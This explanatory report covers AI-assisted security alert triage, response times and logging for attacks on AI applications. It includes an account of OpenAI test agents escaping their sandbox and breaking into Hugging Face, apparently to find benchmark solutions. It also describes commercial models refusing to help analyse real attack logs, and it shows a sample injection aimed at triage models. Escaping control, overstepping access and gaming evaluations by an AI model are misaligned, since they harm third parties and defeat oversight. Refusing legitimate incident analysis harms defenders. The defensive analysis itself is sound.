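OpenAI said in an April 2026 statement that it notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Reviewers escalate potentially serious cases for deeper investigation, and mental health experts help with difficult ones. The criteria are flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. A reviewer who finds a threat therefore has to decide what to do about both the account and the people at risk.

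## Can an AI system do the first review?

The retailer's analysts can open only 300 of their 1,090 daily alerts, so software will have to do part of the first review. It could rank the alerts, recommend verdicts or close alerts by itself. If it ranks an attack too low, the alert stays in the queue, where someone may still find it. If it recommends the wrong verdict, an analyst can overrule it but might accept it. If it wrongly closes an alert, nobody will notice unless the operator rechecks closed alerts.

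### Classifiers trained on analysts' decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier that the security company Sophos uses to close some of the alerts in the SOC it runs for other companies. AACT first assigns each alert to a category, usually according to the rule that raised it. It then calculates what share of the category's alerts analysts chose to investigate over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and for all customers. It makes similar calculations for the accounts and computers named in the alert, and checks when the category last appeared. AACT combines these figures into a score, closes alerts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest.

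In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, and estimated from it that AACT missed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigation. For all but two of the missed alerts, another alert about the same event reached the analysts.

The estimate depends on the analysts' judgement, so an attack that both they and AACT would dismiss doesn't count as a miss. AACT also learns to repeat the analysts' mistakes, and Turcotte and colleagues blame wrong labels for both of the events it missed entirely. If the retailer's analysts got used to closing injections as failed attempts, a classifier like this would learn to close the successful ones too, unless it received data on what the assistant did next.

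On a public set of simulated network attacks, the same method removed 95% of alerts but missed 9% of the malicious ones. A much simpler method, based only on how often alerts in a category had been malicious, removed as many alerts and missed 12% of the malicious ones. A small team could therefore try the simpler method before building a classifier.

Turcotte and colleagues consider AACT hard to manipulate because an attacker would have to keep producing activity that analysts label harmless. This would be much easier against an AI application, where an attacker could send many crude injections to train the classifier to close similar alerts before the real attack.

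### Language models that summarise alerts

In a second design, software gathers the alert and related records into a prompt, and a language model writes a summary and may suggest next steps. The analyst still decides what to do, but if the summary leaves out the assistant's second outgoing email, the analyst may have no reason to open the mail log.

Microsoft has tested this kind of help in randomised trials of Security Copilot, its assistant for security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues) describes four tasks, including summarising an incident and analysing a script. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*, analysts new to the job were 26% faster and 44% more accurate with Copilot. Ndichu and colleagues put the accuracy gain for novices at only 7%, so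 the size of the gain is uncertain. They also note that Microsoft was evaluating its own product and that the trial was unblinded. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 security professionals.

These gains were all reported without a missed-attack rate. An analyst who can quickly summarise a known incident may still miss a real attack among hundreds of false alerts.

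Analysts also need time to check a summary. Ndichu and colleagues propose dividing the time a manual investigation takes by the total time with AI, which includes running the model, checking its output, switching between tools and finishing any remaining work. If the retailer's five-minute review became one minute of waiting, three of checking and two of remaining work, it would take six minutes with the assistant, giving a ratio of 5/6 and slowing the analyst down.

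### Agents that gather evidence

An agent can run its own searches and propose a verdict. In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), one agent reads the alert and chooses the relevant procedures, such as those for strange logins or new accounts. Other agents carry out these procedures by querying logs and user records. One agent, for instance, checks whether two logins were over 500 miles apart and too close in time for anyone to have made the trip. A final agent combines the findings into a report. If any procedure finds cause for concern, the system escalates the alert.

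CORTEX had a false-positive rate of 14.2% on alerts from working SOCs, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but it took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. The main results omit the missed-attack rate. CORTEX's F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, so it could have missed anywhere from none to 36% of them.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attack alerts AI agents missed. The researchers replayed records of a simulated four-day attack through a working SIEM and gave agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to the attack. The agents had to decide what to search for. The researchers compared five common designs, including one that made up to three searches and others that repeated the investigation or reviewed their own answers. These designs sent only 8.5% to 14.0% of alerts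 to analysts, but they missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, with the simplest design missing the fewest.

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3% when at least one search found something. Most designs also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissal ends the investigation. Asking a model to review its own work also made the results worse. One self-review step corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

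The researchers then built AIDA, which requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. One agent plans the searches and commits to a verdict, a second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and cost about 11 cents per alert.

The debate between AIDA's agents probably explains little of its improvement in detection. On a subset with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone caught 50, the same number as the full system. The challenge and final decision cut false alarms from five to one. The improvement in detection more likely comes from how the first agent gathers and records evidence.

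The benchmark is also easier than real triage. Two rules about failed web requests raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA. An operator wouldn't know this in advance, but Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same simulated attack. In a second scenario, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts.

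All these designs used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may do better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 missed 4% of the attacks in one small test and recognised every false alarm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed none in that test but one of five in another. However, the benchmark supplies a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, so the models didn't have to search for the relevant evidence.

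### Deference to the machine's verdict

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how people use an agent's verdicts. The agent is part of Security Copilot and classifies emails that employees report as suspicious. Bono, who works at Microsoft, had 167 outside analysts each judge 25 such emails. One group worked without the agent. A second saw its verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had classified as malicious listed first. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know an agent was involved.

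The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono invented some wrong verdicts and explanations to see how analysts would respond. The table shows the share of emails analysts judged correctly.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and correct | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, and correct | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, but wrong | 46% | 52% |
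| Harmless, but wrong | 54% | 83% |

Correct "harmless" verdicts prevented many false alarms. But when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those without the agent. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict did not defer in the same way when it wrongly called an email malicious, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in those cases.

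Microsoft's product automatically closes the emails that the agent judges harmless. Bono calculated that if the agent made no mistakes, analysts who used it this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and miss 12% of all malicious emails, compared with 21% without the agent. Most of the time saved comes from not reading the emails that the agent clears. If the agent caught only 80% of malicious emails, and 80% of the emails it flagged were malicious, analysts would still find five times as many per minute but would miss 30%. The increase from 21% to 30% was not statistically significant, but analysts can never recover the 20% that the agent misses, because the product closes those emails.

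Bono argues that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. But analysts still caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent wrongly cleared, and closing cleared emails automatically would miss all of these. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong. An operator who wants an independent check should hide the agent's verdict until the analyst has recorded one, as it would with two human reviewers.

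### How much evidence comes from live use?

Ndichu and colleagues sort the 87 core studies in their survey into three tiers by where the evidence comes from.

| Tier | Evidence | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real SOC data or use in a working SOC | 9 |
| 2 | Public benchmarks or detailed simulations | 65 |
| 3 | Limited or synthetic data, or no measurements | 13 |

Four of the nine studies in the top tier share authors with the survey. Only two of the nine concern generative AI. One is the Security Copilot trial with novices, which the survey includes as evidence from a vendor. In the other, 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, mostly to understand commands and to write or edit text. Those figures show how analysts used the model but not whether their verdicts improved. AACT is not among the 87 because it was found too late, but it would add another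 live test.

None of the experiments described here used alerts about attacks on AI applications, but some of the problems would probably carry over. If the retailer's tool log is missing, a search will come back empty, and an agent may conclude that the assistant did nothing. A classifier like AACT would have few past verdicts to learn from when an application is new. But one part of the retailer's triage may be easier than ordinary network triage, because simple software can check whether the assistant opened another customer's record or sent email to an unfamiliar address.

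### Attacks on the triage model

A triage model has to read the attacker's text to judge the email about the late parcel. The attacker can add a sentence aimed at that model, such as a claim that the email is part of an authorised test and needs no review. The attacker can then use one email to attack both the assistant and the triage model. The triage model may be the more valuable target, since it often has access to logs from many applications.

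This problem also exists in ordinary security, because attackers can choose usernames, file names and other text that ends up in logs. Ndichu and colleagues find that few studies test triage systems against attackers who adapt, and they call for urgent work on injection through logs and retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX can be sensitive to prompt injection. Having several agents check one another may not help, because they may all read the same hostile text.

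One defence is to treat log text as data. Software can extract facts such as tool names, record numbers and destination addresses, and give the triage model those instead of the full email. If the model needs the original wording, the prompt should mark it clearly as untrusted. Marking the text may reduce the risk of prompt injection but can't remove it.

The operator should therefore also limit what the triage model can do if an attacker fools it. The retailer's model needs to search the records of one session, but it doesn't need to send email, edit customer records or write suppression rules. The operator could follow AIDA, in which a component without a language model checks each search request and runs it. The triage model could still reach a wrong verdict, but it couldn't take actions the operator hasn't allowed.

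The triage model also shouldn't be able to close severe alerts alone. The retailer could use ordinary software with a fixed rule that alerts a person whenever the tool log shows that the assistant opened someone else's record or emailed a new address. The attacker's text may persuade a model that these actions were harmless, but it doesn't change the log entry that triggers the rule. The retailer can test these safeguards by planting emails that contain instructions for the triage model.

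### Too many alerts or too many shared mistakes?

An AI triage system with serious faults can still be better than leaving alerts unread. Without AI triage, the retailer's analysts might open only about 25 of the 90 real alerts. The best of the five designs that Tsegai and colleagues criticise missed 40.4% of attack alerts, but at that rate it would still send the analysts about 54 of the 90. It also raised almost no false alarms in the benchmark, so analysts would have time left to check some of the alerts it dismissed. These results may not transfer to the retailer's alerts.

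The main argument against relying on an AI system for the first review is that its errors repeat. A model that misjudges one email is likely to misjudge similar ones, whereas one analyst may catch what another misses. An attacker with access to the same product can look for wording that gets past it before sending anything to the retailer. Running the model in several ways offers only partial protection. In the benchmark, all five designs missed the same 26 attack alerts, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent. Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

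Both arguments support ranking alerts rather than closing them automatically. Analysts who can't read every alert may never reach the lowest-ranked ones, but those alerts stay open, so software can move them up if the same sender tries again or the assistant later does something strange. Automatic closure makes more sense where a mistake would do little harm, for example when a filter has removed the hostile text before the assistant read it.

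### Using confidence to decide which alerts go to a person

A triage system can handle the alerts it is highly confident about and pass the rest to people. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the alerts it rates as 10% likely to be attacks turn out to be attacks. An operator can check this by grouping reviewed alerts by score and comparing each group's average score with the share of its alerts that were attacks. If the two differ, the scores need adjusting.

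A language model's stated confidence isn't enough to decide whether activity is an attack. In one of Tsegai and colleagues' examples, AIDA's first agent reported 0.95 confidence that seven ordinary mail logins were an attack, and the final agent corrected it.

If the AI system's probabilities are calibrated, the operator can use the same cost-based threshold as for a detector, which for the retailer was about 0.1%. If AIDA performed as well on the retailer's alerts as it did in its main test, it would close about 990 a day, of which about three (0.3%) would be real attacks. That average is above the threshold, so a person should still review these alerts if the retailer can afford the staff. The retailer could raise the threshold for blocked attempts, where a miss costs much less, and lower it for alerts that involve tool use.

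Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that sends uncertain alerts to a person even when their probability is slightly below the threshold, but the rule has no effect. It treats an alert as highly uncertain when its probability is between 45% and 55%, and the threshold is about 9%, so every such alert is already above the threshold. Their test simulated analysts' decisions.

A more useful signal of uncertainty is whether an alert resembles earlier ones. Turcotte and colleagues compared AACT with DeepCASE, an older system that leaves alerts unscored when it can't confidently match them to known patterns. DeepCASE left 8,558 of 127,152 test alerts unscored on average, and about three quarters of those were attacks, so sending them to people would have been well worth the effort.

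However, a system can also be wrong without signaling uncertainty. AIDA's second agent raised only weak objections to the seven attack alerts that AIDA missed, so a rule that sent strongly disputed cases to a person would have caught none of them. People have to recheck a random sample of closed alerts to find such errors.

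## How fast must people respond, and what can be done before they do?

An attack can continue while an alert waits for its first review, whether by a person or an AI system. The retailer's assistant needs less than a minute to read a hostile email, look up a record and send that record out. No review team can reliably respond faster than that, so the operator has to decide which steps software may take on its own and how quickly people must respond.

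### Four response times

Security teams usually divide a response into four intervals:

- Time to detect runs from the attacker's first step to the first detection.
- Time to acknowledge runs from the alert to the moment someone accepts it.
- Time to contain runs from the detection until the attacker can do no more harm.
- Time to recover runs from containment until the service is working safely again.

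Suppose the theft from the retailer happens at night.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | The assistant reads the hostile email |
| 02:10:01 | The detector flags it and the system pages the analyst on duty |
| 02:10:20 | The assistant sends the customer's record to the outside address |
| 02:16 | The analyst accepts the page |
| 02:24 | The analyst stops the assistant from sending email |
| 09:30 | The developers add a rule on outgoing mail and turn email back on |

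The retailer detected the attack in one second, but the customer's record left 19 seconds later, too soon for the analyst to stop it. The retailer acknowledged the attack in six minutes, contained it in 14 minutes and recovered in about seven hours. That response, which most teams would be happy with, protected only the other customers whose records the sender was after.

In *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, Lorica (2026) argues that security teams measure whether they can detect an intrusion but should also measure how long they take to contain it. He cites a recent case in which an attacker using AI did an estimated two weeks of human work in under ten hours. A company that needs several approvals to revoke a password may be too slow to contain such an attack, even if it fully understands what is happening.

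Average and median response times can hide a very slow response, which may be the one that matters most. If a team contains 99 attacks in five minutes each and one in 60 hours, its average is about 41 minutes and its median is five minutes. The team should therefore also report its slowest responses to severe attacks.

### How queues create delay

A reviewer who spends an average of five minutes on each alert can handle 12 an hour. If ten arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to verdict is 30 minutes, because alerts arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. When several arrive at once, some have to wait, even if the reviewer was idle shortly before.

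The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, random arrivals and random handling times, and takes alerts in order. If the reviewer can handle *μ* alerts an hour and *λ* arrive, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

| Alerts arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |
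| 11 | 92% | 1 hour |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours |
| 12 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Although the reviewer is idle for a sixth of the shift, just 1.5 more alerts an hour would quadruple the delay.

The same thing happens in a larger team. Suppose the retailer hired enough people to review all 1,090 of its daily alerts around the clock from one shared queue. Four people on duty could barely keep up, and the average alert would get a decision in about 26 minutes. Adding a fifth person would cut that to seven minutes, but each person would be idle about a quarter of the time.

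Reviewing severe alerts first shortens their wait without adding reviewers. If one of the 11.5 alerts that reach a single reviewer each hour is severe, and the reviewer always takes it next, severe alerts get a decision in about ten minutes on average instead of two hours. The other alerts wait about ten minutes longer. This depends on ranking severity correctly, because a severe attack ranked low waits with the other alerts.

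The model also assumes that someone is always on duty and that alerts arrive at a constant average rate. If the team leaves at 18:00 on Friday and returns at 08:00 on Monday, an alert that doesn't page anyone can go unread for up to 62 hours.

### Which steps can software take before review?

Automatic steps differ in how many people they affect and how easily someone can undo them.

| Step | Can someone undo it? | Cost of a wrong one | Before review? |
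|---|---|---|---|
| Block the message | Yes, if the filter keeps a copy | One customer gets no answer until staff release the message | Yes, if the detector is confident |
| Hold the action | Yes | One email or payment is late | Yes, for any action that could do serious harm |
| End the session | Partly | One customer starts again, and an agent may leave a task half done | Yes, once the assistant has tried to misuse a tool |
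| Disable a tool | Yes | Every customer who needs the tool has to wait | Briefly, on strong evidence |
| Revoke credentials | No, someone has to issue new ones | Every program that uses them stops working | Only if they belong to a single agent |
| Shut the service | Yes, but not the lost time | All customers lose the service | Rarely |

Holding the action is the best option for the retailer. Its software could hold any email that would send a customer's data to an unfamiliar address. The stolen record would then have been waiting in a queue at 02:16, and the analyst's six minutes would have done no harm. If nobody reviews a held email in time, the software should keep holding it, because otherwise an attacker could get the data by sending the request while the staff are asleep.

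The cost formula for alert thresholds also works for automatic steps, with the cost of a wrong step in place of the cost of a wasted review. Suppose acting at once avoids an average of $5,000 of harm when the attack is real. If wrongly holding an email costs $5, software should hold it whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.1%. If wrongly ending a session costs $20, the threshold is 0.4%. If a wrong shutdown costs $50,000, the threshold is 91%. A shutdown can be justified at a much lower probability when the whole customer database is at risk, but few detectors can identify such cases.

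At a million interactions a day, a mistaken ten-minute shutdown would interrupt about 7,000 of them. If three injections in an hour automatically take the assistant offline, anyone who discovers this can keep it offline with a few emails. A person should therefore decide whether to shut it down, but the operator can authorise the analyst on duty in advance so that nobody has to wake a manager.

As a less drastic step, Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* suggests temporarily blocking or slowing down a user or system that suddenly produces many errors, such as hundreds of failed logins across four systems within ten minutes. A temporary block limits the damage from a false alarm because it ends even if nobody reviews it.

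Detection doesn't help against a fast attack unless it leads to one of these steps. *Your agent detected the attack and ran it anyway* (Churchill, 2026) describes HarnessRisk, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in material an agent reads while doing a legitimate task. Some agent set-ups detected the risk in more than 90% of runs and were still compromised. Churchill concludes that an operator should count only the controls that block something. That is right for a theft that takes 20 seconds, but too strict for an attack that takes days, because a person who reads an alert can still intervene.

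### Saving evidence before containment

Making the forensic copies that CoSAI wants before containment needn't take long. Before the retailer's software ends a session, it can save the conversation, the assistant's memory, the hostile email, any pending tool calls and the settings in use. It should first save whatever disappears when the session ends, since the mail server's records will still be available afterward.

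If copying the evidence fails or takes too long during an active theft, responders should contain the attack anyway. They can often do both by starting with steps that stop the attacker but leave most of the evidence in place, such as holding an email, disabling a tool or cutting a server off from the network. They can then copy the evidence before deleting the assistant's memory or reinstalling the server.

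### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on tasks based on the ExploitGym benchmark. For the test, it had reduced the models' refusals and disabled its usual safety classifiers. The agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they guessed that it stored the solutions to the tasks.

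This was an attack on an AI platform's servers, passwords and networks, not a prompt injection against a chatbot. It is still useful here because Hugging Face described its response in unusual detail, first in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and then in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 actions that investigators could recover. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts.

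| Date (UTC) | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's test environment and taking over an outside machine |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's production systems and gaining control of servers |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

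The first recovered action was at 02:28 on 9 July and the last was at 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days later. Kaspersky describes the agent as operating inside Hugging Face's systems for that whole period. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later clarified that the agents were inside its infrastructure for only about two and a half days.

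The agents got in by uploading datasets with malicious settings to Hugging Face, which runs software to process uploaded datasets. One setting made the software read files on its own machine and return the contents as if they were data. The files included passwords and access keys. Another setting made the software run the agents' code.

On Saturday at 19:53 the agents gained full control of a server. At 21:23 they joined the company's private network with a stolen key, and at 22:43 they used a stolen credential to become administrators of several clusters (groups of servers that work together). Hugging Face had mistakenly given that credential far too much access. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale puts the time from running code on one machine to controlling several clusters at about 13 hours.

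The damage was small for such wide access. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. The names and files of all five suggested a link to the benchmark's tasks. The agents could also change source code, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released. Part of the reason is that the agents weren't trying to do damage, and a human thief with the same access might have done far more. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

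### Why nobody was paged

The attack left many signs. Kaspersky points out that for several days Hugging Face's defences blocked the agents' attempts to make its servers fetch internal addresses, and nobody reacted. The agents also used one key to register 181 devices on the private network without setting off an alert. SANS, a security training organisation, describes much of the early activity as weak signals that each fell below the threshold for escalation.

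Hugging Face uses a language model to triage signals from its security tools. Accounts differ on what went wrong at this point. noze writes that the system never linked the signals while the attack was running. Rowcliffe, in *Three Bugs and a Pile of Unlocked Doors*, writes that the system did link them but failed to rank the result as critical, so it paged nobody.

Hugging Face's own account supports Rowcliffe. In its disclosure, the company credits the correlation of signals with flagging the compromise. Hatagale, working from the technical timeline, likewise reports that the system combined the signals into a coherent picture of an attack but didn't raise the severity or page the on-call team. Even noze mentions that the severity stayed too low. The failure was therefore in severity ranking, although the disclosure doesn't say when the system linked the signals, which may have been fairly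 late.

That missing time makes it hard to calculate how much paging someone would have helped. If the system had done so before 22:43 on Saturday, responders might have kept the agents from becoming administrators of several clusters. At least 5,022 of the recovered actions, or 29%, came later, on Sunday and Monday.

Rowcliffe says the rank was low because each step looked normal by itself. Servers use keys and devices join networks every day, so a system that scores events one at a time will never rank such a chain highly. But Hugging Face's system had already linked the events, so it needed a way to score the whole group. A simple rule could page someone whenever a linked group includes both the same credential appearing in an unexpected place and a new administrator account.

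Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. It closed the flaws in its dataset software, removed the agents from its clusters, and replaced the credentials it knew they had touched, along with many others as a precaution. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. SANS explains that the agents had left benchmark code on the servers, and responders couldn't distinguish it from real rootkits (malware that hides an attacker's presence), so rebuilding was safer than cleaning each machine.

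Hugging Face then changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This fixes the weekend delay, but only for signals that the triage system ranks as high-severity. It would not have helped in July unless the ranking had also changed.

### Analysing the attackers' log

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. Some came from the agents' own logs, which responders had retrieved from the outside machine while stopping the attack. The company used AI agents to rebuild the timeline, find the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of days.

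Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. According to Hatagale, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and they refused much of the work because they did not distinguish analyzing an exploit from launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

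A plain search of the logs found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had split their data into pieces, scrambled it with a key and compressed it. Investigators found about four times as many after unscrambling the data with keys the agents had left in their logs. Hugging Face replaced credentials broadly. If it had replaced only those found in the first search, about three quarters of the stolen secrets would have stayed usable.

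Hugging Face doesn't treat the refusals as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider can't easily tell from a request whether the sender is investigating an attack or preparing one. But responders lose time if they first discover the refusals during an incident. SANS advises companies to test an open model beforehand and not to rely on a provider's process for granting exceptions. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published four days after the disclosure, explains how to set up an open model. A company as small as the retailer may not own suitable hardware, but it can arrange in advance to use an incident-response firm that does.

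### OpenAI's slower response

The agents were also attacking OpenAI, which took much longer to stop them. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk by OpenAI to reconstruct what happened next.

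The agents were using a server for software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet. On 26 June they found a way to run commands on it. On 4 July their activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate through the same server. On 19 July OpenAI identified the renewed attack and began revoking credentials again. On 20 July it learned that its agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that they no longer worked.

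OpenAI detected the agents early but took more than seven weeks, counting from late May, to contain them. The events of 4 July also show why a team should keep watching after it thinks it has contained an attack. OpenAI closed one route, but the agents still had access to the server and a reason to keep trying.

### A theft that took less than two minutes

A team that responds to every alert within minutes can still be too slow. The security website ZeroHunt describes a 2026 case, recorded by the security company Sysdig, in which an AI agent broke in through a flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. The agent obtained cloud credentials and waited 48 minutes before using them. Later it opened eight connections at once and copied the structure of a database and a table of credentials in 113 seconds.

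In the marimo case, the responders' best chance was the 48 minutes before the copying began. If the theft of the credentials had raised an alert in the one-reviewer queue described earlier, the reviewer would have had about an 80% chance of deciding within that time with ten alerts arriving an hour, and about a 33% chance with 11.5. Once the copying began, even the less busy reviewer would have had only about a 6% chance of deciding before it finished, so only an automatic step could have reliably stopped it. At Hugging Face, paging someone on Saturday evening could have prevented a good deal.

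### Practising the response

Kaspersky recommends drills that test how quickly the right people respond to a serious incident, including on weekend nights. It gives no figures on how much drills shorten response times, but a drill does show whether the alert arrives and whether the recipient is allowed to act.

The retailer could send one of its planted test emails at 03:00 on a Sunday and tell one manager in advance, so that nobody warns real customers. The team would time the four intervals. It would also check that the software held the email and saved the evidence, that the analyst could disable the email tool without asking anyone, and that the developers could restore it. In a second drill, the analyst on duty could ignore the page to test whether the deputy is then paged.

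Drills should cover the parts of a response that people rarely use. The retailer can test whether its chosen AI model refuses to analyse real attack commands, and can replace the assistant's database password to see what else stops working. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also recommends having a tested way to contact another organisation that the incident affects, which would have been useful to OpenAI too.

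Companies that run their own infrastructure can test their detectors against the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* is an online replay of the recovered actions. Hatagale suggests running the attack in a test environment and noting which action first raises an alert. It is just as important to check whether that alert would have paged anyone.

### Legal reporting deadlines

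Some legal deadlines start while the response is still under way. These are the main ones for attacks on AI applications.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | To the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk; to the people affected without undue delay if the risk is high |
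| EU: NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in listed sectors, for significant incidents | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, since 11 September 2026 | Early warning of severe incidents and exploited flaws within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours |
| US: Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Companies listed in the US | Public disclosure within four business days of deciding that an incident is material |
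| US: Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Critical infrastructure, once the final rule takes effect | 72 hours for a major incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| California: data breach law | Businesses that hold certain sensitive data | To residents within 30 days of discovery; to the attorney general within 15 days of that notice if it went to more than 500 residents |
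| California: SB 53 | Developers of the most capable AI models | 15 days for a critical safety incident, 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York: data breach law | Businesses that hold certain sensitive data | To residents within 30 days of discovery |
| New York: RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable AI models, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours for a safety incident |

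The United States has no general federal law on data breaches, though banks, healthcare providers and some other businesses have their own rules. Deadlines can also change. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches. An operator's lawyers should confirm each deadline before it goes into the response plan.

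For the retailer, one stolen record would probably trigger only one of these deadlines. The record contained a name, a home address and an order history. If the customer lives in the EU, that is personal data, and a thief who went looking for it plausibly puts the customer at risk, so the retailer should plan to notify the regulator. The California and New York breach laws cover narrower kinds of data, such as a name together with a social security number or medical information, or an email address together with its password, and this record contained none of those. One record is also unlikely to matter to investors.

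The 72 hours start when the retailer becomes aware of the breach, which EU regulators take to mean being reasonably certain that one has happened. In the example, that would be when the analyst finds the second email in the mail server's records. The retailer can't safely gain time by leaving alerts unopened, because under the GDPR organisations are also expected to be able to find out promptly whether a breach has occurred. If an outside vendor runs the assistant and discovers the theft, it must tell the retailer without undue delay.

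The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for serious incidents involving high-risk systems and for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. An ordinary parcel assistant is not a high-risk system. Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the Hugging Face breach.

Organisations often can't establish everything that happened within 72 hours, and the GDPR lets them supply the details in stages. Hugging Face, for example, said on 16 July, three days after it cut off the agents, that it was still assessing whether they had reached customers' data. It stated the extent of their access on 27 July, and three days later it corrected its description of the outside machine they had used. A first report should separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect, and give a time for each statement.

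## What must be logged to reconstruct an attack?

The retailer can tell a regulator what happened only if its systems recorded it at the time, and ordinary server logs record too little. The network, database and mail logs from the night of the theft would show only activity that is normal for the assistant. A saved copy of the outgoing message would show that a customer's record had leaked, but not whether a hostile email or a mistake by the model had caused the leak.

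Standard cloud logs have the same gap. CloudTrail is the account activity log for Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* explains that CloudTrail records each call to a model, but that investigators can see the prompt and answer only if the operator has turned on a separate log.

### The records and the questions they answer

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an action that appears in a log and one that an investigator can reconstruct. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data that came back. The paper also proves that if checking a rule requires a field that the log lacks at every relevant step, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule.

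Suppose the retailer allows the assistant to send a customer's data only to an address on that customer's account. To check whether a message broke this rule, an analyst needs the recipient's address, the text of the message and the addresses on the account when the message was sent. The account addresses are easy to forget, but if the customer has since changed their email address, today's record would make a legitimate message look like a theft.

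CoSAI lists twelve fields that operators should log. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software records its activity, publishes a more technical list in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. A span is the record of one step, such as a model call. Fields marked "opt-in" stay off until a developer turns them on. The table compares the two lists with what someone investigating an injected email would need.

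| Record | Question it answers | CoSAI's field list | OpenTelemetry's client conventions, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | In what order did things happen? | Yes | On by default |
| Identity | Whose permissions did each step use? | Yes | No field |
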